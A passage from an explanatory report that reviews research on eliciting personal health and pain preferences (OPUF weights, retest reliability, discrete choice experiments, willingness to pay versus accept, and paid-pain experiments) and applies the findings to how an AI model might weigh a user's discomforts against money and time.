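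An assistant can leave death out and add money as another item. Suppose each swing lasts one afternoon and the user gives 80 points to receiving €40. Each point is then worth 50 cents. A heat patch that reduces moderate pain to slight pain without causing drowsiness is worth 30 points, or €15, so the assistant should buy it for €10 but not for €20. The assistant can add time in the same way, with an item such as "two hours less on buses".

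The sum of money has to be specific, because a weight applies to one particular swing. A user who thinks of money as "quite important" might give it 80 points whether the sum is €40 or €400. At €400, each point would be worth €5, and the assistant would pay up to €150 for the heat patch.

The discomforts need realistic ranges too. Few users deciding about a painkiller need a comparison with extreme pain, and a change from their usual bad day to a day without pain would be easier to judge. Schneider and colleagues expect their method to work with any system for describing health, so hunger could be added as an item. But their surveys contain no money item, so their results don't show how well people can weigh one.

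### Checking the weights against choices

Schneider and colleagues tested OPUF on 50 people in the UK, who took about seven minutes on average to complete it. To check the weights, they ran a short discrete choice experiment in which each participant made three choices, each between two health states. The program used that person's weights and level ratings to predict the answers. It predicted 120 of the 150 choices (80%) correctly, compared with about 75 expected from guessing. It was wrong about a quarter of the time when the person's values for the two states differed by 0.1 or 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 10% of the time when they differed by 0.3.

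The participants were less consistent between the two preceding tasks. For 30 of the 50, the swing weights implied a different order from the ranking they had just made. Some people in earlier test interviews changed the order on purpose because the second question was worded slightly differently, so a mismatch isn't always due to carelessness.

*Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, Devlin and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, had similar results. The survey took nine minutes on average, and the personal values of the 874 people in the analysis predicted 78% of their choices. They predicted 82% of choices when the two states were far apart and 68% when they were close. In both studies people made the choices within minutes of giving the weights, so the results show that people were fairly consistent during one sitting. Neither study reports how many choices the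 average value set would have predicted, so we can't tell how much the personal questions added.

In the larger study, Schneider and colleagues measured how much each pair of participants differed across all 3,125 health states, then calculated how much of that variation lay between groups. Age, having children, the importance of religion and people's own health made a statistically significant difference, but each explained less than 3% of the variance. Sex, education and income made no clear difference. All the characteristics together, including experience of serious illness, explained about 8%.

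A user's profile is therefore of little help to an assistant in guessing their preferences. If group membership explains 8% of the variance, the error from a default tailored to the user's age, income, family and religion would typically be only about 4% smaller than the error from using the national average (the square root of 0.92 is 0.96). The remaining 92% could come from lasting differences between people, but also from answers that the same people would not give again.

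### The same questions two weeks later

Moolla and colleagues tested this in Germany in March 2023 by giving 330 people an OPUF survey on the nine dimensions of the EQ-HWB-S. A third of the people were from the general population, a third had diabetes and a third had rheumatic disease. Two weeks later, 257 completed the survey again, and the analysis includes 220 of them.

Only 93 of the 220 (42%) put the same dimension first both times. That is better than guessing among nine, but the first choice matters a great deal because all the other weights are measured against it. Agreement on the swing weights was poor (an intraclass correlation below 0.40) for five dimensions, including pain and exhaustion, and moderate for the other four, including daily activities. The paper's abstract reports poor agreement for 70% of the swing weights, but the detailed results give that figure for the level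 ratings.

The anchoring factor, which sets the overall size of a person's losses, was the least reliable part, with a correlation of only 0.12. When Moolla and colleagues used each person's answers to rank all the possible health states, the first and second rankings had an average correlation of 0.26. An assistant that still relied on the first answers two weeks later would often have used a ranking that no longer matched the user's answers.

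The group's average loss for each level of each dimension changed by a mean of only 0.004 between the two surveys, because some people's overestimates cancelled out other people's underestimates.

Some of the changes may have been real. Agreement on swing weights was poor for eight of the nine dimensions among the patients, but for only three in the general population, where agreement was moderate for pain and exhaustion. Moolla and colleagues suggest that some patients answered according to how they felt that day, and symptoms can change within two weeks. The patients were also older, which may explain part of the difference.

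Inattention played a part too. Twenty-four of the 220 people reported a different level of education the second time. About a fifth of the sample gave at least one illogical level rating in each survey, such as rating a more severe problem above a milder one. The researchers had already excluded people with more than two illogical answers, so agreement among all respondents was probably lower.

### What respondents thought they were answering

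Peasgood, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *How well do participants understand the questions asked*, watched 27 people in the UK think aloud as they completed the same kind of survey. Eighteen of them misunderstood something seriously enough to make at least one answer invalid. This happened in 56% of interviews for the level ratings, 48% for the anchoring task, 30% for the swing weights and 19% for the ranking.

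Some people ranked the problems by how much they currently suffered from them, and two put the worst problem at the bottom. In the swing-weighting task, four gave 100 points because they thought this meant a 100% improvement. Others reversed the scale because they felt "no problems" should be zero. One participant struggled with the direction of the scale but still found the survey simple and intuitive. Routine checks would have missed many of these errors, since a person who misunderstands the question can still give consistent numbers.

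Another weakness of the level ratings is that some participants set the three sliders at 25, 50 and 75 straight away, before deciding on an answer. They may have been judging the word "moderate", which sounds like the middle, instead of imagining living with a moderate problem. In the pilot by Schneider and colleagues, the sliders started at 75, 50 and 25. About half the participants left the slider for moderate problems at 50, and about a fifth left each of the others unchanged. The researchers then removed the preset values. If an assistant shows its own guess and asks the user to correct it, the user may likewise leave the guess unchanged even if it is wrong.

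Swing weights also have known biases. Peasgood and colleagues cite research in which the starting value of 100 led people to give too much weight to unimportant improvements. They also cite two studies in which swing weights differed less across dimensions than weights inferred from choices did. If a user gives nearly everything 90 or 100, the assistant will do too much to spare them things they hardly mind.

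Peasgood and colleagues conclude that an interviewer should lead the survey. Clearer instructions alone would probably not be enough, because many participants didn't read the instructions in full even while someone was watching. Interviewers have led or assisted such surveys before. Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L*, helped respondents and offered the survey in four languages. In the original interviews by Devlin and colleagues, the interviewers judged that 72% of respondents understood the tasks and completed them easily. But those interviews took 46 minutes on average, and one of the four interviewers forgot to press a button in all 17 of their interviews, so those respondents got tasks that did not reflect their earlier answers.

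An AI assistant could do part of the interviewer's job at little cost. It could ask the user to explain an answer of 100 in their own words, or point out when their weights contradict their ranking. This might prevent many of the errors that Peasgood and colleagues saw, but their study doesn't show whether the answers would then stay the same for two weeks.

### Weights in the doctor's consultation

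Dowie and colleagues propose using personal values during a medical consultation, with the clinician as guide. Their tool, PUSH (personal utility set for healthcare), is a spreadsheet that leaves out the parts of OPUF they consider too demanding for patients. Patients rate how important avoiding the worst level of each dimension is to them, instead of giving swing weights. They also use a seven-point scale to state how strongly they prefer the worst health state to being dead, or the reverse.

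The clinician then enters the health state that each treatment will most likely lead to, and the spreadsheet calculates that state's value for this patient. For the depressed patient in the example, a drug would greatly improve their mood but cause more pain and trouble with daily activities. With the patient's own weights and a very strong preference for being dead over the worst state, the drug scores 0.60 and talking therapy 0.69, compared with 0.63 for their current health.

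Dowie and colleagues have tried PUSH informally with colleagues and friends, but no trial has tested it. They dismiss reliability over two weeks as irrelevant in practice, arguing that a clinical decision happens once and the patient's values have to be right only at that moment. That argument would hold if the answers changed because the patients did. But if a patient's weights vary at random from one fortnight to the next, today's weights are partly random too, which makes today's decision worse. The argument also fails for an assistant that stores the answers and reuses them.

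Their safeguard, which is better than their argument, is for the clinician and patient to vary the weights, see whether the preferred treatment changes, and revise the inputs if necessary. An assistant can do the same with the painkiller by checking whether the user's weight for exhaustion is well above or well below 44.

### A user's own answer or the average

Population averages have some advantages as defaults. The assistant doesn't have to ask the user any questions, and the German retest shows that the averages can be very stable. Different groups can also rank the dimensions similarly. In *Using the OPUF approach to create a value set for the EQ-HWB-S* (2026), pain, mobility and daily activities had the highest weights in all four samples from the UK and Germany.

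Still, it matters which average an assistant uses. In *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, pain and anxiety/depression were the two most important problems, based on the English public's answers. In the 2024 OPUF study, anxiety/depression had the second-lowest average weight of the five problems. Two value sets can also give similar averages but different scores for the same person. The two that Cheng and colleagues compared gave almost the same mean score, but each person's two scores differed by 0.020 on average.

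Any average also ignores real differences between people, but a noisy personal answer can be even less accurate. Let r be the share of the variance in people's answers that comes from lasting differences between them, which is roughly what a retest measures. An assistant that uses the average for everyone has a mean squared error of r times the variance, because it ignores those differences. Using each person's own answer unadjusted gives an error of 1 − r times the variance, all of it from noise. The average is therefore more accurate whenever r is below 0.5, as it was for the swing weights for pain and exhaustion in the full German sample.

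This doesn't mean that asking is pointless, because the assistant can combine the two:

best estimate = average + r × (answer − average)

The combination's error is then r × (1 − r) times the variance. With r at 0.4, the error is 0.40 times the variance for the average, 0.60 for the user's answer and 0.24 for the combination. So even an unreliable answer can make the estimate more accurate than the average alone, provided the assistant gives it limited weight. For the anchoring factor, with r at 0.12, the estimate should hardly move from the average.

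Noise also affects how to interpret the 8% of variance that group membership explained in the UK study. If only 40% of the variance were lasting, group membership would explain a fifth of the lasting part. A profile would then be more useful than if all the variance were lasting, but it would still leave four fifths of the lasting differences unexplained.

The formula corrects only for random error. It can't fix the answers of a user who read the scale backwards, and it treats a real change of mind as random error.

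For the painkiller, suppose the average weight for exhaustion is 40, the user answers 60 and r is 0.4. The best estimate is then 48. The tablet is the better choice if the weight is below 44, so the average alone favours taking it, while the combined estimate favours going without. But 48 is so close to 44 that the assistant should ask whether the user would rather spend the afternoon sore or drowsy. People seem to handle such choices better than weights. In the German retest, 83% made the same choice both times between the worst health state and being dead, and none of the 27 people in the British interviews seriously misunderstood that question.

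## Choice surveys and how well they predict real choices

An assistant that asks whether the user would rather spend the afternoon sore or drowsy learns only about that decision. In a discrete choice experiment (DCE), people make a series of such choices between described options. Researchers then estimate how much each feature of the options matters and use the estimates to predict choices that nobody in the survey faced. Schneider and colleagues used a short DCE to check personal weights. *The evolving landscape of discrete choice experiments in health* (2025), a review of recent studies, calls DCEs the most common method for quantifying the preferences of patients, the public and health professionals.

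People in a discrete choice experiment (DCE) choose between options, so they don't have to name a price or mark a point on a line. However, each choice shows which option someone prefers but not by how much, so it takes many choices to learn much about one person.

### From a list of features to a set of questions

Morillon, Benkhalti and colleagues (2022), in *Preferences of patients with chronic low back pain about nonsurgical treatments*, surveyed 424 people in Quebec. They first discussed 40 possible treatment features with a small group of patients and kept seven, including the type of treatment, how much it reduces pain, how long the effect lasts and whether sleep problems remain. Each feature had three to six levels. Pain reduction, for example, ranged from almost none to complete relief.

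These levels combine into 5,832 possible treatments and 34 million pairs, counting both orders. The researchers selected 300 pairs in which the features varied independently. If the treatments with the best pain relief had always brought the best sleep too, the researchers couldn't have told whether patients were choosing them for the pain relief or the sleep. Each patient received ten of the pairs at random, plus two checks: a pair in which one treatment was plainly better, and a repeat of an earlier question. Patients could also turn down both treatments, as they can in real life.

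### Turning choices into exchange rates

The usual analysis gives every option a score, V, by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a survey about pain and fatigue, both rated from 0 to 10, and money received produced these weights:

V = −0.4 × pain − 0.2 × fatigue + 0.05 × euros

A point of pain lowers V by 0.4 and a euro raises it by 0.05, so it takes €8 (0.4/0.05) to make up for a point of pain. Making up for a point of fatigue takes €4.

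People don't always choose the option with the higher score, because they make mistakes and care about things the survey leaves out. The logit model therefore turns the difference between two scores into a probability, using the same S-shaped curve that Cedro and colleagues fitted to language models' answers:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Suppose option A is a pain of 3 with €20, and option B is a pain of 1 with no money. V is −0.4 × 3 + 0.05 × 20 = −0.2 for A and −0.4 for B. The difference is 0.2, so the model predicts that people choose A about 55% of the time. It would take €16 to make up for the two extra points of pain, so €20 makes A slightly more attractive than B.

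Software estimates the weights by searching for the values that make the respondents' choices most probable. The exchange rates depend only on the ratios between the weights. If all three weights were twice as large, a point of pain would still be worth €8, but people would choose more consistently, picking A 60% of the time.

The 55% could mean that every user is close to undecided, or that 55 users in 100 would always take the money and 45 never would. The difference matters to an assistant, but not to a health service that only needs to know how many people will accept. Both are probably partly true, since people sometimes change their answer when they see the same pair again, as they did in Abdel Haq and colleagues' study.

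Researchers can also measure value in years of life instead of money, as Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014) did in *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*. If a healthy year adds 0.5 to V and pain takes away 0.2 for every year it lasts, a year in pain adds 0.3. That is 0.6 of what a healthy year adds, so the pain has a health utility of 0.6. But people again have to imagine dying early, which an assistant can avoid by using euros or hours.

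Best-worst scaling is a related method in which people pick the best and worst items from a list. In one version, the list contains the features of a single option, such as slight pain, moderate drowsiness and a saving of €10. A user who picks the saving as best and the drowsiness as worst has given two answers without comparing whole options. However, these answers don't show whether the user would accept the option, and the resulting weights can differ from those of a DCE on the same subject. An assistant could use this method to find out which discomforts a user minds most, but it would still need some choices involving money to price them.

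### Too few answers from each person

Ordinary DCEs combine the answers of hundreds of people because nobody answers enough questions alone. In the English value set study, *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, each person judged only seven of 196 pairs. Bansback and colleagues note that a survey with two options per question needs at least as many questions as weights. Morillon and colleagues' features and levels require 18 weights, but each patient judged only ten pairs. *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states* (Feng, Hole and colleagues, 2018) lists the lack of a numerical value for each respondent as a disadvantage of DCEs.

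An assistant needs many answers to estimate even one exchange rate, such as euros per point of pain. Suppose it already knows how much a euro matters to the user and keeps offering about €16 for two extra points of pain, which is close to the amount that would leave the user indifferent. With the weights above, the estimate of €8 per point would have a standard error of about €6 after ten answers. Reducing the error to €2 would take about 100 answers. These figures may be too pessimistic, because weights from a group survey treat differences between people as chance, and one person may answer more consistently than a group.

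Hierarchical models reduce the number of questions by using what is known about other people. They estimate how preferences vary across the group and treat each person as a departure from the average. Suppose half of all users want €4 to accept an extra point of pain and the other half want €12. Before the assistant asks anything, its best estimate is €8. If the user then refuses €20 for two extra points, the chance that they are in the €12 half rises from 50% to 61%, and the estimate rises to about €8.90. After five such refusals, it is about €11.20. As with the formula for combining a rating with the average, a few answers move the estimate only part of the way towards the user's own value. The starting average could come from an earlier survey or a language model's guess.

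The assistant can also choose better questions. Offering €100 for the two points would be almost useless, because about 99% of the first half and 98% of the second would accept. Offering €48 for six points separates the halves much better, and a single refusal raises the estimate to about €10. If every question offered money for six points, about 11 answers would reduce the standard error to €2. This assumes that six points of pain are exactly three times as bad as two, which is doubtful because utility falls much faster when pain is severe.

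In *Evaluation of Factors Relevant to Pain Control Among Patients After Surgical Treatment*, Baxter, Cho and colleagues (2021) used software that chose each pair of painkillers based on the patient's earlier answers. They then used a hierarchical model to estimate weights for each patient.

No one has established how many questions it takes to make such personal weights reliable. Morillon and colleagues used ten per person in their hierarchical model. Ozdemir, Chen and colleagues estimated individual weights from eight, and added one more question to check attention (*Parturients’ Stated Preferences for Labor Analgesia*, 2022). With so few answers, each person's estimates depend heavily on the rest of the group, so a user with unusual preferences will look more ordinary than they are.

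### What patients give up for pain relief

Baxter and colleagues surveyed 321 patients who had had hand surgery at a Michigan hospital, asking them to choose between painkillers to take after an operation. On the survey's scale, raising pain relief from low to medium was worth 18.6 points to the average patient, and raising it from medium to high was worth 6.9. Making side effects unlikely instead of likely was worth 14, so the average patient would accept medium instead of high relief to avoid likely side effects, but would not accept low relief. Raising relief from medium to high was worth the same as cutting the price of the prescription from $25 to $10. Making side effects unlikely was worth more than cutting the price from $25 to $0, the largest price difference in the survey, so the survey can't show how much patients would pay for it.

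Patients differed widely in how much weight they gave pain relief. On average, it accounted for 26% of the total weight of all seven features, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the scores are normally distributed, about two thirds of patients gave it between 11% and 40%. The 39 patients who had never taken opioids gave it 20% on average and were more concerned about addiction than the others.

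Fabian, Brown and Cisneros (2025), *Exploring pain management preferences*, surveyed 301 Californians aged 40 and over. Each made 16 choices between treatments such as opioids, cannabis and over-the-counter drugs. On average, avoiding a 90% chance of side effects mattered almost as much to them as improving pain by three levels, from severe to none, instead of by one. The first added 0.55 to an option's score and the second added 0.59. Each benefit was worth between $5 and $15 per treatment. A more exact figure is hard to give because respondents didn't weigh every dollar equally. Raising the price from zero to $2 lowered the score by 0.27, but the next $3 lowered it by only 0.12. Fabian and colleagues estimated one set of weights for everyone, so their results don't show how much individuals differed.

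A feature's share of the total weight depends on the range the researchers chose, so an assistant shouldn't read cost's share as a general measure of how much someone cares about money. Cost had 8% of the weight in the hand surgery study in Michigan, where the painkillers cost at most 25 US dollars. It had 28% when Ozdemir and colleagues surveyed 248 women in Singapore shortly before they gave birth, but the epidurals in that survey cost between 300 and 2,000 Singapore dollars. Comparing the weights for pain and cost within a study is more useful. In Singapore, lowering the pain score from 4 to 1 had 18% of the weight. If every dollar counts equally, that makes it worth about 1,100 Singapore dollars, or 360 per point for the whole labour. Most of the weights varied significantly between women.

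Some patients accept more pain to avoid an unpleasant treatment. In *Patient preferences for analgesia in lung surgery*, patients compared an epidural with a single local injection. More than 90% would accept more moments of pain to have the injection, and 60% would choose it even with pain at all 20 assessments after the operation. But 7% preferred the epidural even when the amount of pain was the same. Being able to move about after surgery was among the patients' most important considerations.

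Studies of rheumatoid arthritis show more clearly how poorly an average can describe individual patients. *Patient preferences on rheumatoid arthritis second-line treatment* divided Swedish patients into three groups. Two groups, which together made up 72% of the patients, would accept a drip instead of tablets if it reduced the risk of severe side effects from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. The other 28% would rather keep the tablets. *Physical function and severe side effects matter most to patients with RA* found two groups among people in the first years of the disease. Severe side effects mattered most to 43%, while the other 57% cared more about physical function, social and emotional functioning, and even frequent mild side effects than about severe ones. None of the disease-related characteristics tested predicted which group a patient was in, so an assistant might not be able to tell from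 medical records.

Back pain patients also disagreed about what matters. Morillon and colleagues found six groups, and pain reduction mattered most to only one of them, which had 16% of the patients. The others cared more about the type of treatment, and two groups rejected steroid injections. Across all patients, pain reduction had 19% of the weight and sleep problems had 10%. None of the four surveys by Baxter, Fabian, Ozdemir, Morillon and their colleagues has a separate feature for tiredness or drowsiness. Real data could therefore replace the €8 for pain in the example more easily than the €4 for fatigue.

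### Shortcuts, labels and tired respondents

Respondents can make a difficult survey easier by ignoring some features, which distorts exchange rates even if every answer is sincere. If half the people in the example ignored the money, the estimated weight of a euro would roughly halve, and the price of a point of pain would rise from €8 to about €16. Others may consider only one feature, for instance by always choosing the option with less pain. Their answers are consistent but don't show how much money would change their minds. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well DCEs predict behaviour in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*. They name both habits as possible reasons for wrong predictions but did not measure them.

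Feng and colleagues tested how question format affects respondents in an online survey of 6,618 people. Some compared two lives that differed in length and in all five EQ-5D dimensions. About 70% of them agreed that they sometimes really didn't know which to choose, yet 90% were confident about their choices. Others always had a shorter life in full health as one of the two options. This was easier, but many people picked the healthy life all 12 times. Showing the options as a picture instead of a table didn't reliably prevent this shortcut. In one version, 15% took it with a table and 23% with a picture, while in another, 13% took it with a table and 7% with a picture.

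The labels in a choice survey may affect answers as much as the numbers. Fabian and colleagues described the chance of side effects as small (20%), moderate (60%) or high (90%). Going from no side effects to a 60% chance lowered an option's score by 0.22, and going from 60% to 90% lowered it by another 0.33. Respondents may have reacted more to the word "high" than to the extra 30 percentage points. Baxter and colleagues' survey described pain relief only as high, medium or low, so each patient had to decide what "medium" meant. An assistant can avoid some of these problems by describing outcomes in terms the user already knows, such as "about as sore as yesterday".

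Fatigue with the survey seems to be a smaller problem, at least for averages. In the hardest version of Feng and colleagues' survey, people spent about 20 seconds on the second question and 15 on the twelfth, which could reflect either practice or boredom. Bansback and colleagues got similar results from ten questions per person and from 15 per person in a smaller sample, but they had already excluded the 17% of respondents who finished the survey in under three minutes. In a short chat, an assistant would have more trouble spotting a user who answers carelessly to get rid of the questions.

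Even people who answer a survey carefully may choose differently in reality, a difference called hypothetical bias. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) suggests that it arises when the questions leave out part of the real situation, when people have no settled preference, or when they think they can gain by exaggerating. The paper cites analyses of willingness to pay, mostly in transport, whose estimates of the median bias range from 25% to 300%. Suppose a user says they would pay €15 for a heat patch. If that is 25% too high, they would really pay €12, and an assistant would be right to buy the patch for €10. If it is 300% too high, they would pay only €3.75, and the purchase would be a mistake.

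### Predictions compared with real health choices

Quaife and colleagues looked for studies that had used a discrete choice experiment (DCE) to predict people's choices and then compared the predictions with what people did. Six had suitable data on individuals, covering choices such as whether to have a vaccination, a screening test or a treatment. The surveys correctly predicted the choices of 88% of the people who took up the offer, but only 34% of those who refused it.

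The high figure is weak evidence that the surveys predict real choices well, because most people in these studies accepted. Of 844 predictions based on the surveys, 636 were correct. Predicting that everyone would accept would have been correct 638 times.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise with studies published up to July 2024. They analysed ten studies, including most of the earlier ones, and found hit rates of 89% for taking up and 52% for refusing. The true rate for refusing could plausibly be between 32% and 72%. The table shows eight of the 12 sets of results, and its last column shows how often predicting the more common choice for everyone would have been right.

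| Real choice | People | Acceptances predicted | Refusals predicted | All correct | Same guess for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination (2019) | 418 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 63% |
| Bowel cancer screening (2019) | 406 | 99% | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Bowel cancer screening (2022) | 568 | 98% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Preventive tuberculosis treatment | 204 | 97% | 43% | 83% | 75% |
| Breathing mask for sleep apnoea | 138 | 65% | 63% | 64% | 59% |
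| Mouth device for sleep apnoea | 138 | 47% | 80% | 62% | 56% |
| Heart check at a pharmacy | 133 | 92% | 22% | 43% | 71% |
| Advice on drinking at a pharmacy | 162 | 28% | 65% | 55% | 73% |

In six of the 12 sets, the single guess would have been right more often than the survey. The comparison slightly favors the guess, because nobody knows the more common choice in advance. But an assistant that can look up how many people usually accept an offer would often have predicted choices as well as the survey without asking its user anything.

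The flu vaccination result, from *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, shows that much better predictions are possible. That paper compared several survey formats and statistical models. Zhang and colleagues found that the type of model used there predicted refusals better than others. It allows for differences between people in both their preferences and how consistently they choose. But one research team ran all the studies with that model, so something else about the team's work may explain the success. Excluding three studies that share an author lowers the hit rates to 85% and 39%.

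Surveys predicted acceptance of vaccinations and screening better than acceptance of treatments. This matters for an assistant because a vaccination is over in minutes, while a patient with sleep apnoea has to put up with a mask or mouth device every night. The surveys predicted choices about those two devices only slightly better than a single guess did, and comfort presumably plays a large part in those choices.

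Failing to predict refusals is also more worrying than failing to predict acceptances when an assistant acts on its predictions. Suppose half of 100 users would refuse an offer. An assistant that correctly predicts 89% of acceptances and 52% of refusals would expect about 69 users to accept, but about a third of those 69 would refuse. The assistant should therefore check with the user before accepting an offer such as €10 for an hour of hunger, unless the user's earlier answers leave little doubt.

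The studies have weaknesses. In some, the researchers could follow up only about a quarter of respondents, who may have been more cooperative than the rest. In a study of chlamydia screening, patients went from the questionnaire to an appointment where a doctor offered them the test, so the questions may have influenced their decision. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues found no study testing whether the exchange rates from a DCE match those in real choices. A survey can correctly predict that someone will have a vaccination and still be far off about how much soreness they would accept to save €10.

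For the early appointment, the most relevant comparison is Salampessy, Ikkersheim and colleagues (2022), *Do patients' preferences prevail in hospital selection?*. They surveyed 1,109 Dutch patients with cataracts and 631 with breast cancer about hospitals that differed in quality, waiting time, travel distance and whether someone such as a family doctor had recommended them. They then used insurance claims to see where the patients had gone. According to the survey, 54% of the cataract patients would choose a hospital known for high quality, but only 34% did. For breast cancer, the survey predicted 59% but the actual figure was 22%, and most patients went to hospitals nearby.

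The patients may have underestimated in the survey how much they dislike travelling. If so, an assistant that relied on those answers would send tired users on journeys they would rather not make. But the survey also showed each hospital's quality next to its distance, and many patients may never have seen quality figures when they made the real choice. Their claims would then show what they chose with less information, rather than what they wanted. An assistant can help separate the two explanations by showing the user the waiting time, the bus journey and the clinic's quality together, and recording which appointment they take.

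## Payments for real discomfort

Researchers running laboratory experiments, unlike those using insurance records, can control what people know when they choose and can carry out whatever people choose. They offer money for an electric shock, a burst of heat or a minute of unpleasant noise, and anyone who accepts receives both the money and the discomfort. The discomfort lasts only seconds or minutes, and participants don't have to imagine an early death.

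### Paying to avoid it or accepting money to bear it

The same discomfort can have two prices. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to avoid it, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to bear it. For the user waiting for dinner, willingness to pay is the highest fee they would pay to eat an hour sooner, and willingness to accept is the lowest sum they would take to eat an hour later.

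Loss aversion pushes willingness to accept above willingness to pay, even though both prices weigh an hour of hunger against money. For a loss-averse person, handing over €10 is worse than missing out on €10, and an extra hour of hunger is worse than one they already expected. Budgets widen the gap further, because people can't pay more than they have but can ask for any amount.

*New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* cites a survey in which physicians gave losses from their current income three times the weight of equal gains. Suppose the hungry user weighs money the same way and would accept no less than €12 to wait another hour. They would then pay at most about €4 to wait an hour less, so they would refuse €10 to eat an hour later and also refuse to pay €5 to eat an hour earlier.

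An assistant therefore can't take a price from one kind of decision and use it in the other. A user who once paid €3 to eat 20 minutes sooner may want far more than €9 to eat an hour later. The seller also influences which price applies. One delivery service promises dinner at eight for €30 and offers €10 back for waiting until nine. Another promises it at nine for €20 and charges €10 extra for eight. Both offer the same options, but this user would eat at eight with the first service and at nine with the second. An assistant could remove the difference by listing the options as "eight o'clock for €30 or nine o'clock for €20".

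### An auction that rewards an honest answer

People asked for the least they would accept have a reason to name a higher figure, as in a negotiation. Many experiments remove that reason with a random-price auction, also called the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

Suppose €12 is the least the hungry user would accept to wait the hour, and they say so. A computer then draws a sum between €0 and €20, with every sum equally likely. If it draws €12 or more, the user waits and receives the sum drawn. If it draws less, they eat on time and receive nothing. A draw of €16 would leave them €4 better off than if they had eaten on time.

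Suppose they say €15, hoping to get more. This changes the result only if the draw falls between €12 and €15. At €14, for example, they miss a deal that would have left them €2 better off. If they say €9 instead, the result changes only if the draw falls between €9 and €12. At €10, they have to wait for €2 less than the hour is worth to them. Any other draw gives the same result as an honest answer, so answering honestly is never worse and sometimes better.

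The penalty for a slightly wrong answer is small, however. If the stated price is off by d, and the draws are spread evenly over a range R that includes both prices, the average loss is:

d² / (2R)

With a range of €20, an error of €3 costs 9/40 of a euro, or about 23 cents, and an error of €1 costs 2.5 cents. The auction therefore gives people a good reason not to name an absurd price, but little reason to think hard about the exact one.

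An assistant could use the same idea without a lottery. The user sets a minimum payment for an hour's delay, and the assistant accepts any offer that reaches it. The user does best by setting an honest minimum, as long as the offers don't depend on it. A delivery service that knew the user's minimum was €12 would have no reason to offer €16, so the assistant should keep the minimum private.

### What people charge for pain

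In *The aversive value of pain in human decision‐making*, Slimani, Rainville and Roy (2022) offered 90 people money to take electric shocks ranging from barely painful to the strongest each person would tolerate. One group saw offers spread evenly between $0 and $5, and a second saw offers between $0 and $10. The third group's offers also went up to $5 but were spread unevenly.

The payment people wanted for a shock rose with roughly the square of the pain they expected. If someone wanted 50 cents for a pain of 20 out of 100, by this rule they would want $2 for a pain of 40 and $4.50 for a pain of 60. The Cardiff interviews about long-lasting pain showed a similar pattern. An assistant that knows a user's price for a mild ache should therefore expect the user to want more than twice as much for an ache twice as strong.

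People who saw offers of up to $10 wanted more money for the same pain than people who saw offers of up to $5. eLife reviewers of an earlier version of *The aversive value of pain in human decision‐making* found the data compelling but thought that other explanations remained possible. Slimani and colleagues also found that people asked for more if they scored higher on harm avoidance or lower on persistence.

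An earlier British experiment measured what people would pay to avoid pain. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering* describes how Ivo Vlaev and colleagues gave volunteers cash and one electric shock, then let them spend the cash to avoid more shocks and keep the rest. The results, published in 2009, showed that the price people put on a given pain depended on which other pains they could compare it with and how much money the researchers had just given them.

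*Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence that prices depend partly on the pain itself and not only on such surroundings. In three experiments in Zurich, 330 people each felt a single painful stimulus on the forearm. They rated it on the usual scales and then chose repeatedly between 10 Swiss francs without further pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. Someone who refused 17.50 francs but took 20 had a price of 10 francs, the difference between 20 francs and the 10 they could have had without more pain. At the end, a computer picked one choice at random and the researchers carried it out.

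Each experiment had a milder and a stronger version. In the third, everyone received the same heat, but half had anaesthetic cream on their skin and half had a placebo. The table gives the average price for the list version of the task and the average pain rating, rescaled from 0–10 to 0–100.

| Experiment | Price, milder pain | Price, stronger pain | Rating, milder pain | Rating, stronger pain |
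|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 5.59 francs | 16.43 francs | 49 | 59 |
| Heat, 48 °C or 50 °C | 4.53 francs | 18.11 francs | 39 | 54 |
| Heat, 50 °C, with anaesthetic or placebo | 5.19 francs | 20.66 francs | 67 | 56 |

The prices separated the groups far better than the ratings did. In the third experiment, the people given the anaesthetic rated their pain higher than the placebo group did, but their prices did not show this reversal. Almost all of them thought they had the placebo, and Garagnani and colleagues suspect they had expected a real painkiller to remove the pain completely.

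People who had felt only one pain thus agreed quite closely on what it was worth. In the shock experiment, prices ranged from 0 to 15 francs for the milder shock and from 10 to 25 francs for the stronger one. But everyone chose from the same list of sums. Slimani and colleagues' results suggest that a list with higher sums would have raised all the prices, perhaps without making the two groups harder to tell apart. Prices can therefore distinguish pains well within one set of questions and still be a poor guide to what a pain is worth outside it.

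The sums in different laboratories fit this reading. People in Zurich wanted about 18 francs for five seconds of heat at 50 °C when the price list went up to 40 francs. Slimani and colleagues never offered more than $10, even for shocks at the limit of what people would tolerate. The pains aren't directly comparable, and volunteers for pain experiments probably mind pain less than most people do. Still, nobody in Zurich refused the highest sum on the list, so the €149 that one AI model required for a moderate shock looks high.

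Researchers can also estimate one person's price. In *Distraction from pain depends on task demands and motivation*, each participant answered 26 offers of between $0 and $3 (Canadian) for a heat pain of 60 out of 100. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each participant's answers, as Cedro and colleagues did with language models, and used it to estimate the sum for which that person would accept the pain 95% of the time. Twenty-six questions are a lot to ask about one discomfort, but an assistant could collect the answers without an interview by recording how the user responds to real offers.

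### How an arbitrary number sets the price

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people come to an experiment with a settled price for discomfort. They chose an unpleasant noise because it has no market price and people can sample it before they decide. In the first experiment, 132 people, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. The researchers asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked another group the same question with 50 cents, and asked a third group neither question.

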